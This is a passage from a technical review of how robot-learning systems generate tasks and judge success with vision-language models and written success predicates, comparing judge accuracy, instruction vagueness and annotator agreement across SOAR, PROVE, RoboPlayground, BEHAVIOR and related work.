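A question used to check both whether a task is available and whether it succeeded can still leave part of the task unchecked. SOAR turns "Move the orange crayon from the blue plate to the table" into "Is the orange crayon currently on the blue plate?" This works well for checking availability. If SOAR also used it to judge the result, an attempt would count as a success while the gripper was still holding the crayon in the air, because the crayon would no longer be on the plate. Zhou and colleagues note that SOAR could not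 always reuse the question, but they don't give the success question for this example.

Some of the human-written tasks are vague too. In 28 of the 36, the robot has to put an object in or on something, or take it out again and put it on the table. But one scene includes "move the green marker to the left side", and another has a similar task with a spoon. The left side could mean the left half of the table or anywhere left of where the marker started, and the robot's left may not be the camera's left. If it means left of the starting point, the last frame isn't enough to judge success, because it doesn't show where the marker started.

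SOAR recorded 364 successful attempts in the scene with the marker. The published figures don't divide these among the scene's six tasks, so readers can't tell whether the judge was less reliable on "left" than on "in the wooden bowl". A fixed task list is at least easy to repair. Someone could draw a line down the middle of the table and rewrite one sentence, and the new wording would apply to every later attempt.

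### The 546 attempts that people checked

Zhou and colleagues labelled 546 of SOAR's attempts by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 78.87% of them. The judge identified every real success (recall 1.0), but only 63% of the attempts it marked as successes had actually succeeded (precision 0.63).

These figures imply that the judge accepted about 312 attempts, of which about 196 had succeeded and 115 had failed. It never rejected a successful attempt. The success rate was 57% according to the judge and 36% according to the people who checked the attempts.

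The judge accepted 57% of the 546 attempts in the checked sample, but only about a third of the 30,582 in the full public dataset. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they chose the sample, which may not be representative, so the precision measured on it may not hold for the other recordings.

The audit also doesn't sort the 115 mistakes by cause. CogVLM may have misread the picture or accepted a marker near the middle as being on the left, or the question may have covered only part of the task. Judging by the task list, most of SOAR's tasks have a clear end state, so misread pictures probably explain most of the errors, but nobody measured this.

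Wang and colleagues, who built RADAR, blame SOAR's false successes on wordy answers and visual hallucinations. They present RADAR's three-step judge as the remedy and call SOAR's judge "single-stage". But SOAR's appendix describes the same three steps, so if RADAR's judge is more accurate, something else must explain it, perhaps a better vision-language model.

### Training without the sentence

SOAR improved despite these labels, largely because of how it trains its policy, which never receives the instruction. Instead, an image-editing model called SuSIE takes the instruction and the current camera image and generates a picture of how the scene should look a little later, for example with the gripper closer to the block. The policy then controls the robot to make the real scene match this picture. Each attempt consists of five rounds of 20 steps, with a new picture for each round.

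For training, the system uses hindsight relabelling, which replaces the drawn goal with a frame that the robot reached a few steps later in the recording. Suppose the robot was told to put a lemon in a bowl but dropped it beside the bowl. The recording is a wrong example of that task, but it still correctly shows how to get from one frame to the next few, whatever the instruction meant.

The success label still has some influence because SOAR retrains only on attempts the judge accepted. Zhou and colleagues write in an appendix that the system doesn't use the success labels, but they describe this filter elsewhere. A false success adds a less relevant recording to the training set but doesn't give that recording the wrong meaning.

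Across the ten scenes, the average success rate rose from 28% to 57% when the researchers added each scene's own recordings to the original training data. On six of the tasks, they also compared SOAR with a policy that receives the instruction directly and so learns from the sentence attached to each recording:

| Training data | SOAR's policy | Policy that receives the instruction |
|---|---|---|
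| Original data only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus recordings from the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus recordings from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute SOAR's advantage to relabelling. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt to open a drawer, the policy that receives instructions learns to repeat the failure when asked to open the drawer. This explanation is sensible and fits the slight drop when that policy trained on recordings from all ten scenes. But recordings from the same scene added 32 points to that policy and only 25 to SOAR's, so false labels didn't stop it from learning. SOAR also started with SuSIE's training on internet images, which could help it with unfamiliar objects.

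Relabelling doesn't make a vague task more definite either. If the task were to tidy a counter, SuSIE would have to generate an image of a tidy counter, and the policy would then try to match that image. The interpretation of "tidy" would come from the image model, which SOAR never updates.

### Where later systems get their tasks and labels

Later projects have made it easier for robots to run unattended, but a 2025 study of autonomous collection by Mirchandani and colleagues found that detecting success remained one of the major burdens, along with resetting objects and keeping conditions stable. For some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than a large number of autonomous attempts. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a separate survey from the one by Gao and colleagues, describes these results.

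*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the robot company AgiBot and its university partners, notes that different people often handle data collection, training and deployment, and that they may interpret success criteria differently. To address this, RoboClaw gives one vision-language model control of all three stages. A person sets the overall task, such as placing a tube of primer (a cosmetic) in a drawer. The model picks the next step from a set of candidates, writes the instruction for the policy, decides when the step is complete and starts a reset.

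This should remove some misunderstandings between stages, although the model could still interpret the same instruction differently at different times. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model's verdicts agreed with a person's. They report that over five rounds of collection, the robot's successes in 50 trials rose from 21 to 43 for placing a bottle of body lotion and from 2 to 23 for inserting a lipstick into a narrow slot. Manual collection took 2.16 times as much human time for the same amount of data.

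RoboClaw also tidies a dressing table, and this task shows how people can make tidying fairly definite. The storage organiser has labelled compartments for the bottle, the primer and the lipstick. The researchers divided the job into four skills, three of which end with an object in its labelled compartment.

The fourth skill is wiping up spilled toning water with a tissue. Li and colleagues write that success depends on the quality of a continuous motion, which must cover the area "sufficiently", but they give no threshold. The number of successes rose from 11 to 26 in 50 trials, but another team couldn't reproduce that score from the description alone. The reset reportedly worked 39 times out of 50, which is also puzzling because they don't explain what it means to undo a wipe once the tissue has soaked up the water.

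The judge's prompt in *Tether* requires the robot to complete the task "without disrupting other objects in the scene", a condition that the task sentence leaves out. A robot that put the pineapple on the shelf but knocked over the bowl should therefore fail. Liang and colleagues used the same condition when they labelled all 1,946 attempts by hand. Against those labels, the judge had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 89.6%.

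This is far better than SOAR's 0.63, but the improvement can't be credited to the shared condition alone, because *Tether* also had a newer model, more cameras and pictures from before the attempt. The high score shows that a model can apply a written standard to six simple tasks much as the people who wrote it would. If the human labellers had ignored the bowl, some of the judge's correct rejections would have counted as errors.

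RADAR gives its proposer more freedom, within the limits of the movements that people demonstrated. When an attempt and its reset are both judged "true", the system repeats the task instead of asking for a new one. If a lenient judge accepted almost anything as a folded towel, the robot would therefore keep folding towels badly and storing the results until a reset failed. Wang and colleagues illustrate their real-robot trials with examples such as towel folding but give no success rates for them, so there is no way to tell whether this happens.

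Some recent systems rely more on explicit criteria or human help. According to Qin and colleagues, Zero2Skill compares the scene with written task criteria after each attempt and each reset, retries if something has gone wrong, and calls a person after a set number of retries. Using this process, it collected 50 successful demonstrations of clearing a desktop. UPS requests a correction from a person when it finds that the policy can't complete a task. RoboLineage combines video with operators' notes and the robot's logs to find the stage where attempts fail.

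The five systems with the fullest published descriptions compare as follows:

| System | Source of the tasks | Basis of the success label | Labels that people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT | A language model, from a description of the scene | Not stated | None reported |
| SOAR | A human-written list, from which the system chooses | Last frame and a yes-or-no question | 546 |
| *Tether* | A human-written list, from which the system chooses | Pictures from before and after, with a condition about other objects | 1,946 |
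| RADAR | A vision-language model, limited to demonstrated movements | Last frame and a question written during evaluation | None reported |
| RoboClaw | A person, with a model choosing the steps | The controlling model's own assessment | None reported |

People checked the labels only in the two systems where people also wrote the tasks. AutoRT and RADAR, where a model invents the tasks and wording is most likely to cause problems, have no published error rate for their labels. These records therefore show that models propose vague tasks, but not how often the vagueness led to a wrong label.

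More of the usual hand-labelling wouldn't be enough to find out. If a person and a judge disagree about the cord, their yes and no don't show whether one of them missed a loop behind the monitor or whether they have different ideas of "neatly". The proposer would have to record what the task meant before the attempt, and each judge would have to describe what it saw as well as give a verdict.

Qin and colleagues report one case with such descriptions. Two models, FLORA and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed a recording of a robot assembling a toy aeroplane, and both described a part falling off. FLORA scored that step as a failure, while GPT-6 Astra scored it as suboptimal.

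## How far judges agree, and what the wording changes

The two models that reviewed the toy aeroplane described what they saw, but most studies record only verdicts. Their agreement figures therefore don't show whether judges disagreed because one misread the scene or because they interpreted the instruction differently. A few studies happen to hold one of these causes fixed.

### Where people put things

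A text-only test rules out misperception. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks objects off the floor and puts them where its owner wants them. They tested its planning on 96 written scenarios, each with objects, two to five places to put them, and one person's preferences, such as light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. A language model had to predict where each new object should go.

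Without the person's preferences, the model (a version of GPT-3) matched their choice for 45.6% of new objects, compared with roughly 30% for random guessing. Its choices were sensible but often differed from the person's. When the model saw a few of the person's placements and summarised them as a rule, it got 91.2% right. With a human-written rule, it got 97.5% right. The objects and the model stayed the same, so the improvement came from telling the model what the person wanted.

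The researchers designed the scenarios to cover many sorting habits, so the 45.6% doesn't measure how much real households differ. They also asked 40 people which of two sets of placements better fitted a stated preference. Their answers matched the benchmark's 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if "equally good" counts as a match, so people who are told the preference mostly agree on which placements fit it.

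The real robot put 85% of 240 objects in the right place. Its overhead camera found 92.5% of them, its classifier categorized 95.5% of those correctly, and its arm handled 96.2% successfully. With the owner's rule written down, the language model chose the right destination every time, so all the failures came from finding, classifying or handling objects.

"Household organization is so personal," said Jeannette Bohg, one of TidyBot's designers, in Stanford News' *This robot learns to clean your space just the way you like*. Survey data support this. *Housekeep* (2022), a benchmark for tidying virtual homes, collected ten opinions on where each of 268 objects belongs in each of 17 rooms. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges), was "fair to moderate" for about 90% of the data, which by the usual convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers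 had already dropped the two most dissenting opinions in each ten, so agreement across the full set would have been lower. Agreement was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which people keep in different places.

In *Break Out the Silverware* (2025), annotators looked at photographs of real kitchens and chose the cupboard or drawer most likely to hold a given item. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.372 on pictures from 74 kitchens. In a separate development set, it was 0.49 for bottle openers and 0.27 for Tupperware. The questions contained no vague words and had right answers, since the owners had said where they kept things, but the annotators had to guess the owners' habits. A judge given a photograph and the instruction "put the Tupperware away" would have to make the same guess.

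### Two definitions of one chore

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, came close to measuring how much people differ over what counts as a finished chore. They took 100 chores from an American time-use survey and paid freelancers $15 per definition to describe each chore's starting state and goal. The freelancers snapped blocks together on a screen instead of writing code, and software turned the blocks into logical statements that a simulator could check. Each chore got two definitions because household activities have what the researchers call "inherent subjectivity".

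A person defining success for a chore can add requirements that the chore's name doesn't imply. In one published definition, the goal for "serving hors d'oeuvres" requires the sausages and the cherries to be on separate trays, so a robot that served a mixed tray would fail.

Each chore had two definitions, but the researchers print only one example definition for each of two chores, and their account of the crowdsourcing gives no figure for how much a chore's two definitions differed. Their procedure probably reduced the differences, because they sometimes added a number to a chore's name, as in "packing four lunches", and first offered freelancers objects from how-to articles about the chore.

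Someone could still measure the difference by applying both goals to the final states of the project's 500 successful demonstrations, which people performed in virtual reality. Because the simulator tracks where every object is, this would give the disagreement *d* without any misperception, at least where the two freelancers had chosen the same objects. The successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one definition for each of its 1,000 chores.

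### People and models watching the same attempts

People agree more about what a robot did than about where Tupperware belongs. For *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a collection of robot failures, two annotators independently reviewed the same recordings and agreed 92.5% of the time. The failure codes assigned by Google's Gemini overlapped with the final human annotations by 82.2% on average, with partial credit for partly correct lists.

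Judges can agree on a vague word if someone has written down what it means. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, with a kappa of 0.85. "Quality" is at least as vague as "neat", but the engineers had descriptions to follow. For example, when the task was to move one object near another, medium quality allowed at most one collision or one drop. No engineers rated the attempts without the descriptions, so the study can't show how much the descriptions helped.

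In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored from 1 to 10 how well robots carried out tasks. The reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, so if they all marked failures down, that alone would have produced some of the agreement.

*RoboGaze* (2026) gives better evidence about perception. Two annotators checked each of 914 computer-generated robot videos for failures. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. The question was the same for every clip, so agreement most likely fell because people miss more when there is more to watch, although the longer clips may also have shown harder tasks.

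Task completion can be harder to judge than other aspects of an attempt. Reviewers for *RoboGrade* (2026) rechecked 756 episodes that its screening rules had flagged as doubtful. The initial and final labels matched in 73.2% of these episodes on task completion, 82.4% on the severity of any harm, and 89.4% on the type of retry. The reviewers could see the initial labels, which would normally make agreement more likely. These rates describe hard cases, since the reviewers accepted 90% of 400 unflagged episodes unchanged.

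Some evaluations leave out ambiguous cases. For *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) took one attempt from each of 200 public robot datasets, and one person labelled them all and found 65 ambiguous. RoboJev, a model trained to judge robot attempts, was right on 93.3% of the other 135, and GPT-6 Astra on 92.6%. About a fifth of the training episodes went through a similar filter. These came from public datasets and had labels from other models, and Chen required GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to agree on them with high confidence. Chen describes the 65 as cases where a judge shouldn't confidently label something it can't observe. Some may have had unclear instructions instead, but there was only one labeller and no reasons were recorded, so it's impossible to tell how many.

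Chen also shows that RoboJev distinguished successes from failures better when it had more images. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time when it had ten frames and any extra final views. With only the final frame, this fell to about 78%.

SOAR's judge was too lenient, but a judge can also be too strict. In *OSCAR* (2026), a judge model given only the instruction and 32 frames matched people's labels on 78 of 100 real clips, 50 of which were successes. This works out to a kappa of 0.56. The judge rejected 90% of the failures but recognised only 66% of the successes. Its prompt allowed a "yes" only if the robot had "fully completed" the task. The word "fully" may have made the judge strict, or the judge may have failed to see some of the successes.

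### Conditions written before the outcome

The closest thing to a trial of explicit criteria against bare instructions is *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November. It used 6,500 human-labelled simulated attempts at 65 short kitchen tasks, such as closing a blender lid. A fairly small judge model, given the instruction and images of the end of the attempt, agreed with the human labels 82.52% of the time. When the model wrote a list of success conditions before seeing how the attempt had ended, then checked the final images against the list, agreement rose to 96.83%, cutting disagreements by more than four-fifths.

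The model writes its list of requirements in three steps. It starts from the instruction alone and tends to add requirements nobody intended, such as closing a cabinet door that was open before the robot arrived. It then corrects the list using the starting scene and a picture of the target object. Finally, an image generator draws how the finished scene might look, and the model uses the drawing to add details such as where the object should rest. The drawing may contain errors, so the model checks the result without it.

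This changes more than the wording, because the list can include facts about the starting scene. In one example, the robot was supposed to lower the heat under a kettle but turned the knob up, and the knob still ended within the low range. The final images look fine, so only someone who knows where the knob started can tell that the attempt failed. A list written from the starting image can include the knob's starting position.

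GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, reached only 86.12% with the bare instruction, 3.6 percentage points more than the small model. The written conditions improved the small model's result by 14.3 points. If weak image understanding were the main problem, the stronger model should have helped more. But it also lacked the starting image, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording was the cause.

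The researchers also trained a faster judge, PROVE-Lite, which receives only the final images and a fixed list of conditions for each type of task. It agreed with people on 91.20% of attempts. It had no picture of the starting scene, so extra evidence at judging time can't explain its lead over the small model with the bare instruction. Its training on the full system's verdicts might explain the lead, since it could have learned to interpret images better as well as what to look for.

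### The 243 attempts in SEES

*SEES* (2026) describes a system that finds the steps a robot fails most often and practises them in simulation. It includes an audit, released in September, of two ways to tell whether a step is finished. The audit used 243 attempts at individual steps, taken from 100 runs of two long kitchen tasks.

One method used a judge model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the current step's instruction and images from three cameras after each short burst of movement, then classified the step as complete or incomplete. The other used a learned termination signal, a small network attached to the robot's policy that estimates from the policy's internal features whether the step is over. The simulator's check provided the correct answers.

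| | Judge model with the bare instruction | Learned termination signal |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 59.9% | 94.0% |
| False successes | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| Average timing error | 112.6 control steps | 10.8 control steps |
| First failed step correctly identified | 45.0% | 92.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for successes with the F1 for failures, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The false-success rates correspond to 43 attempts for the judge model and 8 for the termination signal.

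The judge model did badly, but the audit can't show why. A judge can't directly access the true final state, so it estimates that state from the images and applies its own test of success to the estimate. The simulator applies its built-in test to the true state. The audit counts how often the two verdicts differ, which can happen because the judge's estimate is wrong, because its test differs from the simulator's, or both.

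One of the instructions in *SEES* is "Place the knife on the cutting board". Suppose the judge answers "yes" while the gripper is still holding the knife against the board. It may have failed to detect that the gripper was closed, or it may have detected this and still counted a knife touching the board as being on it. The audit would record the same false success in both cases.

Comparing the judge with the termination signal doesn't help, because the signal had an advantage in both respects. It was trained on recordings that marked the frame where each step ended, while the judge model had only the sentence. From those recordings, the signal could learn what a finished step looks like through the robot's cameras and what the people who prepared the data counted as finished.

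Asking the judge model repeatedly may have added errors. A single early "yes" from the judge apparently counts, whereas the system accepts the termination signal only after it stays at or above 95% for three consecutive control steps. If a judge had a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" at each of 30 independent checks, it would make at least one such mistake in 26% of attempts.

The simulator's success checks may be wrong too. The audit used RoboCasa365, the same simulated kitchens used by Lyu and colleagues, who found that the built-in checks agreed with people on only 69.09% of attempts. If the checks in the audit have similar faults, a person might have accepted some of the 43 false successes. *SEES* warns against drawing general conclusions about judge models from this result.

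### Asking whoever set the task

When a person gives an unclear instruction, the robot can ask what they meant. The improvement from 69.6% to 97.1% that Chisari and colleagues reported comes from three tasks in four kinds of scene, with 20 attempts at each combination. Averaged over the three tasks, the success rates were:

| Scene | Image matcher that can't ask | Model that can ask |
|---|---|---|
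| Only one object of each kind | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Clutter of the same colour | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Several objects of the same kind | 76.7% | 95.0% |
| Several of the same kind, and the user wants a new one | 10.0% | 96.7% |

Nearly four-fifths of the overall gain comes from the last row, where the user might want the yellow cup but the robot had practised with the blue one. The image matcher looks for the cup from its training and has no way to learn that the user wants a different one. The result therefore mostly shows the value of being able to tell a robot which cup to take, and shows less about the value of noticing that "the cup" is unclear.

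The same experiment contains a clear failure of perception. A version of the model that was prompted but not fine-tuned did almost perfectly with the cup and the bowl, but it failed every attempt to put bread on a baking tray in the two simplest scenes. It failed because it couldn't find the tray, and no answer from the user would have fixed that.

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, gave a language model a scene graph, which is a list of the objects in view with their properties and relative positions. The model looks up the relevant entries before it acts or asks a question. In 100 simulated tabletop trials for each type of problem, the system using Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 99% of underspecified instructions, such as "place something over the green bowl". It detected a missing object 96% of the time but a duplicate,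 such as a second red block, only 77% of the time, and it completed 51% of the tasks with duplicates. When there are two red blocks, the model can pick up either one and appear to have followed the instruction.

Duplicate objects also show that wording and perception are not fully separate. "The red block" is clear until a second red block is on the table, so a judge has to look at the scene to tell whether the phrase is clear. The trials made the conversation easier than it would be in a kitchen, because the simulation supplied the missing target when the model named the right type of problem.

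Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the clarity of an instruction separately from the robot's chance of success. An instruction counts as clear if it identifies one object and one destination. They train the estimator on a plan's success or failure only when the instruction was clear. This is sensible because the success rate for an unclear task would depend on whose interpretation was used to label the results.

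All three studies deal with missing details about which object to move or where to put it. They don't test words like "neatly" or "clean", so they don't show whether a question and an answer would also settle a vague standard.

Vague instructions can be easier to clarify when they come from a model, because the robot can question it at any hour. Poor detection of ambiguity also matters less. If about half of the instructions a system flags as ambiguous are actually clear, a person would soon tire of its questions, but a robot can ask a model about every task.

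A person who answers "in the cupboard" is usually reporting a preference, but a model may have proposed "put the mug away" without any particular destination, in which case its answer creates the standard. That is good enough for labelling episodes, provided the model answers before the attempt and the judge receives the answer. A model that answers after seeing everything heaped at the back of the counter might give that as the intended result. Lyu and colleagues fix their conditions before looking at the result for the same reason.

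A model can also answer the same question several times without seeing its earlier answers. If it answers "cupboard", "shelf" and "dishwasher", its sentence had no settled meaning. But the model doesn't have the owner's authority, so it may choose the cupboard every time and still be wrong for the household, as the 45.6% in Wu and colleagues' test suggests.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have varied the wording alone. In a simple experiment, several judges would label the same episodes from the same images, once with the loose instruction and once with an explicit criterion, and the researchers would calculate kappa for each wording.

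Half of the tasks should be vague, such as tidying a counter, and half definite, such as putting a mug in the sink. If wording causes most of the disagreement, the explicit criterion should raise kappa a lot for the vague tasks and very little for the definite ones. If perception is the main cause, kappa should stay low with both wordings. A third prompt, with extra text of the same length that doesn't define success, would show whether judges take more care over longer instructions.

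The judges should include at least three people and three models from different developers. Models can label both versions in separate sessions, but each person should see only one, because people would remember the explicit criterion. Every judge should write down what is on the counter before giving a verdict, so that the researchers can tell whether judges interpreted the task differently or saw different things.

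With 300 episodes, about half of them successes, and 80% agreement between two judges, the standard error of kappa would be about 0.05, small enough to detect a change of about 0.15. The researchers should also report the plain percentage of agreement, because a strict criterion can make successes rare, and kappa then falls easily. For example, if two judges each accept half of the episodes and agree on 85%, kappa is 0.70. If they each accept only 5% under a stricter criterion and agree on 96%, kappa drops to 0.58 even though they disagree less often.

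Running the models would cost almost nothing. Chen puts the computing cost of RoboJev at about 19 cents per thousand verdicts. Most of the expense would be the time people spend labeling the episodes.

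## Task formats that demand a success test with the proposal

Since 2023, several groups have built robot systems that produce a success test along with the task. The early ones add a test to a task that a person has chosen, while a system from June 2026 requires a model to supply a test for each task it invents. These systems all practise in simulation, where a program can look up every object's position, so their tests are much easier to write than a test for a real kitchen.

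### A function for every step

Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, gave a simulated robot arm 18 tasks that people had written, such as returning a package by mailbox. For each task, a language model (GPT-3) wrote a short function that takes the simulator's state at the start and end of an attempt and returns true or false. The model received only the instruction and the names of the objects and their parts, so it couldn't fit the test to the outcome.

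The model rewrites instructions that are too vague before it writes any test. In one worked example from the researchers' prompt, "Stack the blocks on top of each other" becomes an instruction to put the maroon block on the navy one and the violet block on the maroon one. In another, the robot has to fetch the ingredients for an omelette, and the rewrite lists eggs, butter, cheese, mushrooms, salt and pepper. The fridge also holds milk, which some cooks would add, but the rewrite specifies one recipe without it.

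The model then splits the task into steps and writes a function for each step as well as for the whole. For the package, the robot has to open the mailbox, put the package inside, raise the flag and close the lid. The functions rely on a few ready-made checks that the researchers programmed themselves:

| Check | When it returns true |
|---|---|
| In contact | The two objects touch |
| On top of | The objects touch, and the contact points within about 8° of straight up |
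| Inside | At least 75% of the object's bounding box lies within the container's |
| Activated | A hinge or slide is near the end of its range, as when a lid is open |

A bounding box here is the smallest upright box that fits around an object. The language model specifies that a task needs "inside", but it does not set the 75% threshold. "Inside" therefore has the same meaning in every task, and anyone can change the threshold in one place. A judge that decides from a photograph whether a sock is "in" the washing machine also applies a threshold, but one that nobody can look up.

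The prompt also sets a convention for details that the instruction omits. If the task is to move a sock into the washing machine, the model should assume that the door started closed and require the robot to close it again. If the instruction begins "with the washing machine opened", the door may stay open. Some people would prefer a different convention, but this one is part of the function, so the proposer and the judge can't disagree about it.

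A written function can still omit something important. The prompt's example for moving a milk carton from a shelf only checks that the carton is no longer on top of the shelf, so a robot still holding the carton in the air would pass. SOAR's yes-or-no questions can have the same weakness.

Ha and colleagues used the functions during attempts as well as afterwards. When a step's function returns false, the robot tries the step again from wherever the objects have ended up, with a new random choice of grasp or placement, and moves on only when the function returns true. The recordings therefore include recoveries from mistakes. Policies trained on them succeeded 67.0% of the time on average across five kinds of task, compared with 32.2% for policies trained on successes without retries. The researchers graded these trials with functions they had written by hand, so lenient machine-written tests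 can't have inflated the scores.

### Tasks in people's own words

RoboPlayground, which Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, lets people create tests for a robot policy without programming. A person types a request, for example for a tower of two blocks with the blue one above the red one. The system turns it into a task in a simulated world of coloured, lettered and numbered blocks. It represents the task as a tuple, a fixed list of five parts:

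T = (A, ρ₀, G, ℓ, V)

A is the set of objects, or assets. ρ₀ is the probability distribution over starting arrangements, and the simulator draws a new arrangement from it for every attempt. G is the success predicate, ℓ is the main wording of the instruction, and V is a set of paraphrases for checking that the policy works with other wordings.

Two tasks can share the same instruction ℓ and still differ in everything else. For "Place the red block on the left side of the blue block", one version of the success test G might accept any position further left, while another requires the blocks to be within five centimetres of each other. A policy that leaves a wide gap would do well on the first version and fail the second. The two versions could also check for success at different times. Wang and colleagues conclude that a sentence can't serve as the unit of evaluation, because two laboratories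 could report different success rates for the same words and both be right.

The paraphrases all share one success test, G, so if a policy's score drops when the wording changes, the test can't be the cause.

A language model turns a sentence into a tuple by filling in a fixed form called a task schema, which has fields for the task's name, its objects, its goal conditions and the way to set up the scene. The system writes code only after the model has completed the form. This makes missing details much easier to find, since software can detect an empty field more easily than an omission in a sentence. The entries may still differ from what the person had in mind. For example, if someone asks for a tower without naming any blocks, the model has to choose them.

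RoboPlayground lets users look at the result and ask for changes. It sorts each request by how much it alters the task. Small adjustments keep the original predicate, while larger ones may replace it. The system saves every validated version with a summary of the goal and a fingerprint of the code, so a researcher can trace a score to the exact test behind it. The format doesn't seem to burden users, who type ordinary sentences. In a study with 26 people, mostly students, 18 preferred RoboPlayground to an earlier task generator and a commercial coding assistant.

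### Trying out the goal before the robot does

A precise success test can still be wrong, for example if it requires an arrangement of blocks that can't exist. RoboPlayground checks for such errors before it accepts a task.

The software first checks whether the goal is logically possible. If the goal requires block A to support B, B to support C, and C to support A, no arrangement will satisfy it. The software represents the support relations as a graph and looks for such loops. It also checks that every movable block rests on the table, either directly or through other blocks.

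The software then runs a physical trial. It places the blocks directly in the goal arrangement and runs the simulation for 50 steps with the robot idle, so that the blocks can settle. G must then return true. The simulation runs for another 50 steps, during which no block may drift more than a centimetre. A vertical shift of more than two centimetres counts as toppling.

If a task passes the trial, its goal arrangement can exist and stay put, and its predicate returns true for that arrangement. The trial doesn't show that the robot can get there from the starting arrangement, because the software skips the steps in between. A predicate that always returned true would also pass. Wang and colleagues don't describe a trial with arrangements that should fail, although one would be easy to add. The starting arrangement would be an obvious choice, since a task that is already complete at the start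 is useless.

If a task fails, specialised repair programs try to fix it for up to five rounds. They can move objects, loosen a geometric limit or rewrite part of the predicate. The last two change what counts as success. This doesn't harm the labels if the changes come before the attempt and the judge receives the final version, but the original sentence may no longer describe the task well.

When the researchers switched off all the checks, 96% of the generated tasks compiled but only 12% worked. Checking the text of the code raised the share that worked to 96.2%, and checking that the code compiled raised it to 100%. The experiment can't show how often the physical trial catches an unstable goal, because there were only 26 tasks and none were still failing when the trial was switched on.

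### What BDDL can express

RoboPlayground writes its predicates in Python, which can express almost any condition. A narrower language limits the conditions a model can specify but makes them easier to check. RATs uses one such language, BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language), which comes from the household simulator BEHAVIOR. The freelancers who defined chores by snapping blocks together were also writing BDDL, though they didn't see the code.

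A BDDL task lists its objects, its initial conditions and a goal condition. Srivastava and colleagues define the initial conditions as simple statements that are true at the start of every attempt, and the goal condition as a logical expression that must be true for the attempt to count as a success. Both use predicates such as "on", "inside" and "open". The goal can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", or apply them to all objects of a kind.

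BDDL takes its name and syntax from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which programmers use to describe a problem so that a planning program can search for a sequence of actions. BDDL leaves out the planning and describes physical states. A BDDL goal can require a cup to be on a shelf, but the language has no natural way to require the robot to put it there gently.

Somebody has already decided what each BDDL predicate means. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, food is "cooked" if it has reached a set temperature, which is 74°C for a chicken leg, 63°C for a crab and 58°C for a squash. A person can write a goal about cooked chicken without knowing these temperatures, and two judges who use the simulator will still agree on whether the chicken is cooked.

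*BEHAVIOR-1K* also addresses borderline cases. In the first version of BEHAVIOR, a window changed from "not open" to "open" as soon as it was open a crack, and the task changed from unfinished to finished. The newer version uses two predicates, "open" and "closed", with a gap between them. When a person defines a goal as "not open", the software replaces this with "closed", on the assumption that people who ask for a window not to be open want it fully shut. A window that is open a crack now fails both goals, so the robot has to open it further or shut it fully. The same treatment applies to "filled" and "empty", and to "folded" and "unfolded".

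A BDDL goal specifies only part of the final scene, and anything it doesn't mention can end up anywhere. This is convenient when a chore involves two objects in a furnished house, but it also means a robot could knock a vase off the table while putting away a cup and still succeed.

### When the robot proposes for itself

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) requires a success test for tasks that a model makes up. Its system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), lets a simulated robot play before anyone assigns it a job. During play, language models propose tasks and write programs to carry them out. When a program succeeds, the system saves its useful parts in a library of skills, so a wrong success label can put faulty code into the library.

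In RATs, the proposer's prompt asks the model to behave like a curious child of three or four who reaches for an object and does one simple thing with it. The reply must contain the task as a sentence, the objects and furniture involved, and the goal as a list of predicates from a catalogue. The sentence can be whimsical, but the goal has to use terms that the simulator can evaluate. The prompt rules out "Stack", which the simulator doesn't support. AutoRT's prompt, by contrast, asked for creative tasks without specifying how to tell when they were done.

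Another model, the environment creator, turns the proposal into a BDDL specification. In the published example, the sentence asks the robot to pick up the butter and put it on the plate. The specification declares one piece of butter and one plate and starts each on its own patch of the kitchen table. The goal has a single condition:

On(butter, plate)

This specification is shorter than the sentence and omits the requirement to "pick up" the butter. It covers only where the butter must end up, so a robot that managed to push it onto the plate would pass.

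The proposal then goes through several checks:

1. Software compares the specification with the proposal. Every object, piece of furniture, region and predicate must match. (The creator's instructions warn it not to swap a black book for orange juice.)
2. If something doesn't match, the creator gets one chance to repair the specification, and the software checks it again.
3. The simulator sets up the scene twice, using two random seeds, which are numbers that fix random choices such as an object's exact starting position. Both times, the scene must load and display properly, every object must be there, and no objects may start badly overlapping. Each goal predicate must also return an answer without an error.
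4. If the task fails, it goes back to the proposal stage, without using up one of the robot's attempts.

Sending a task back takes very little compute. In a log of ten rounds of play, proposing tasks and writing their specifications took about 2.5% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), while diagnosing failed attempts took 40.5%.

These checks establish that the test runs, but RoboPlayground establishes more. Zhang and colleagues list no trial that puts the butter on the plate and waits to see whether it stays, and no check that the goal is false at the start. RATs keeps its tasks simple and its objects familiar, so impossible goals may be rare, but a proposer with more freedom would need both checks.

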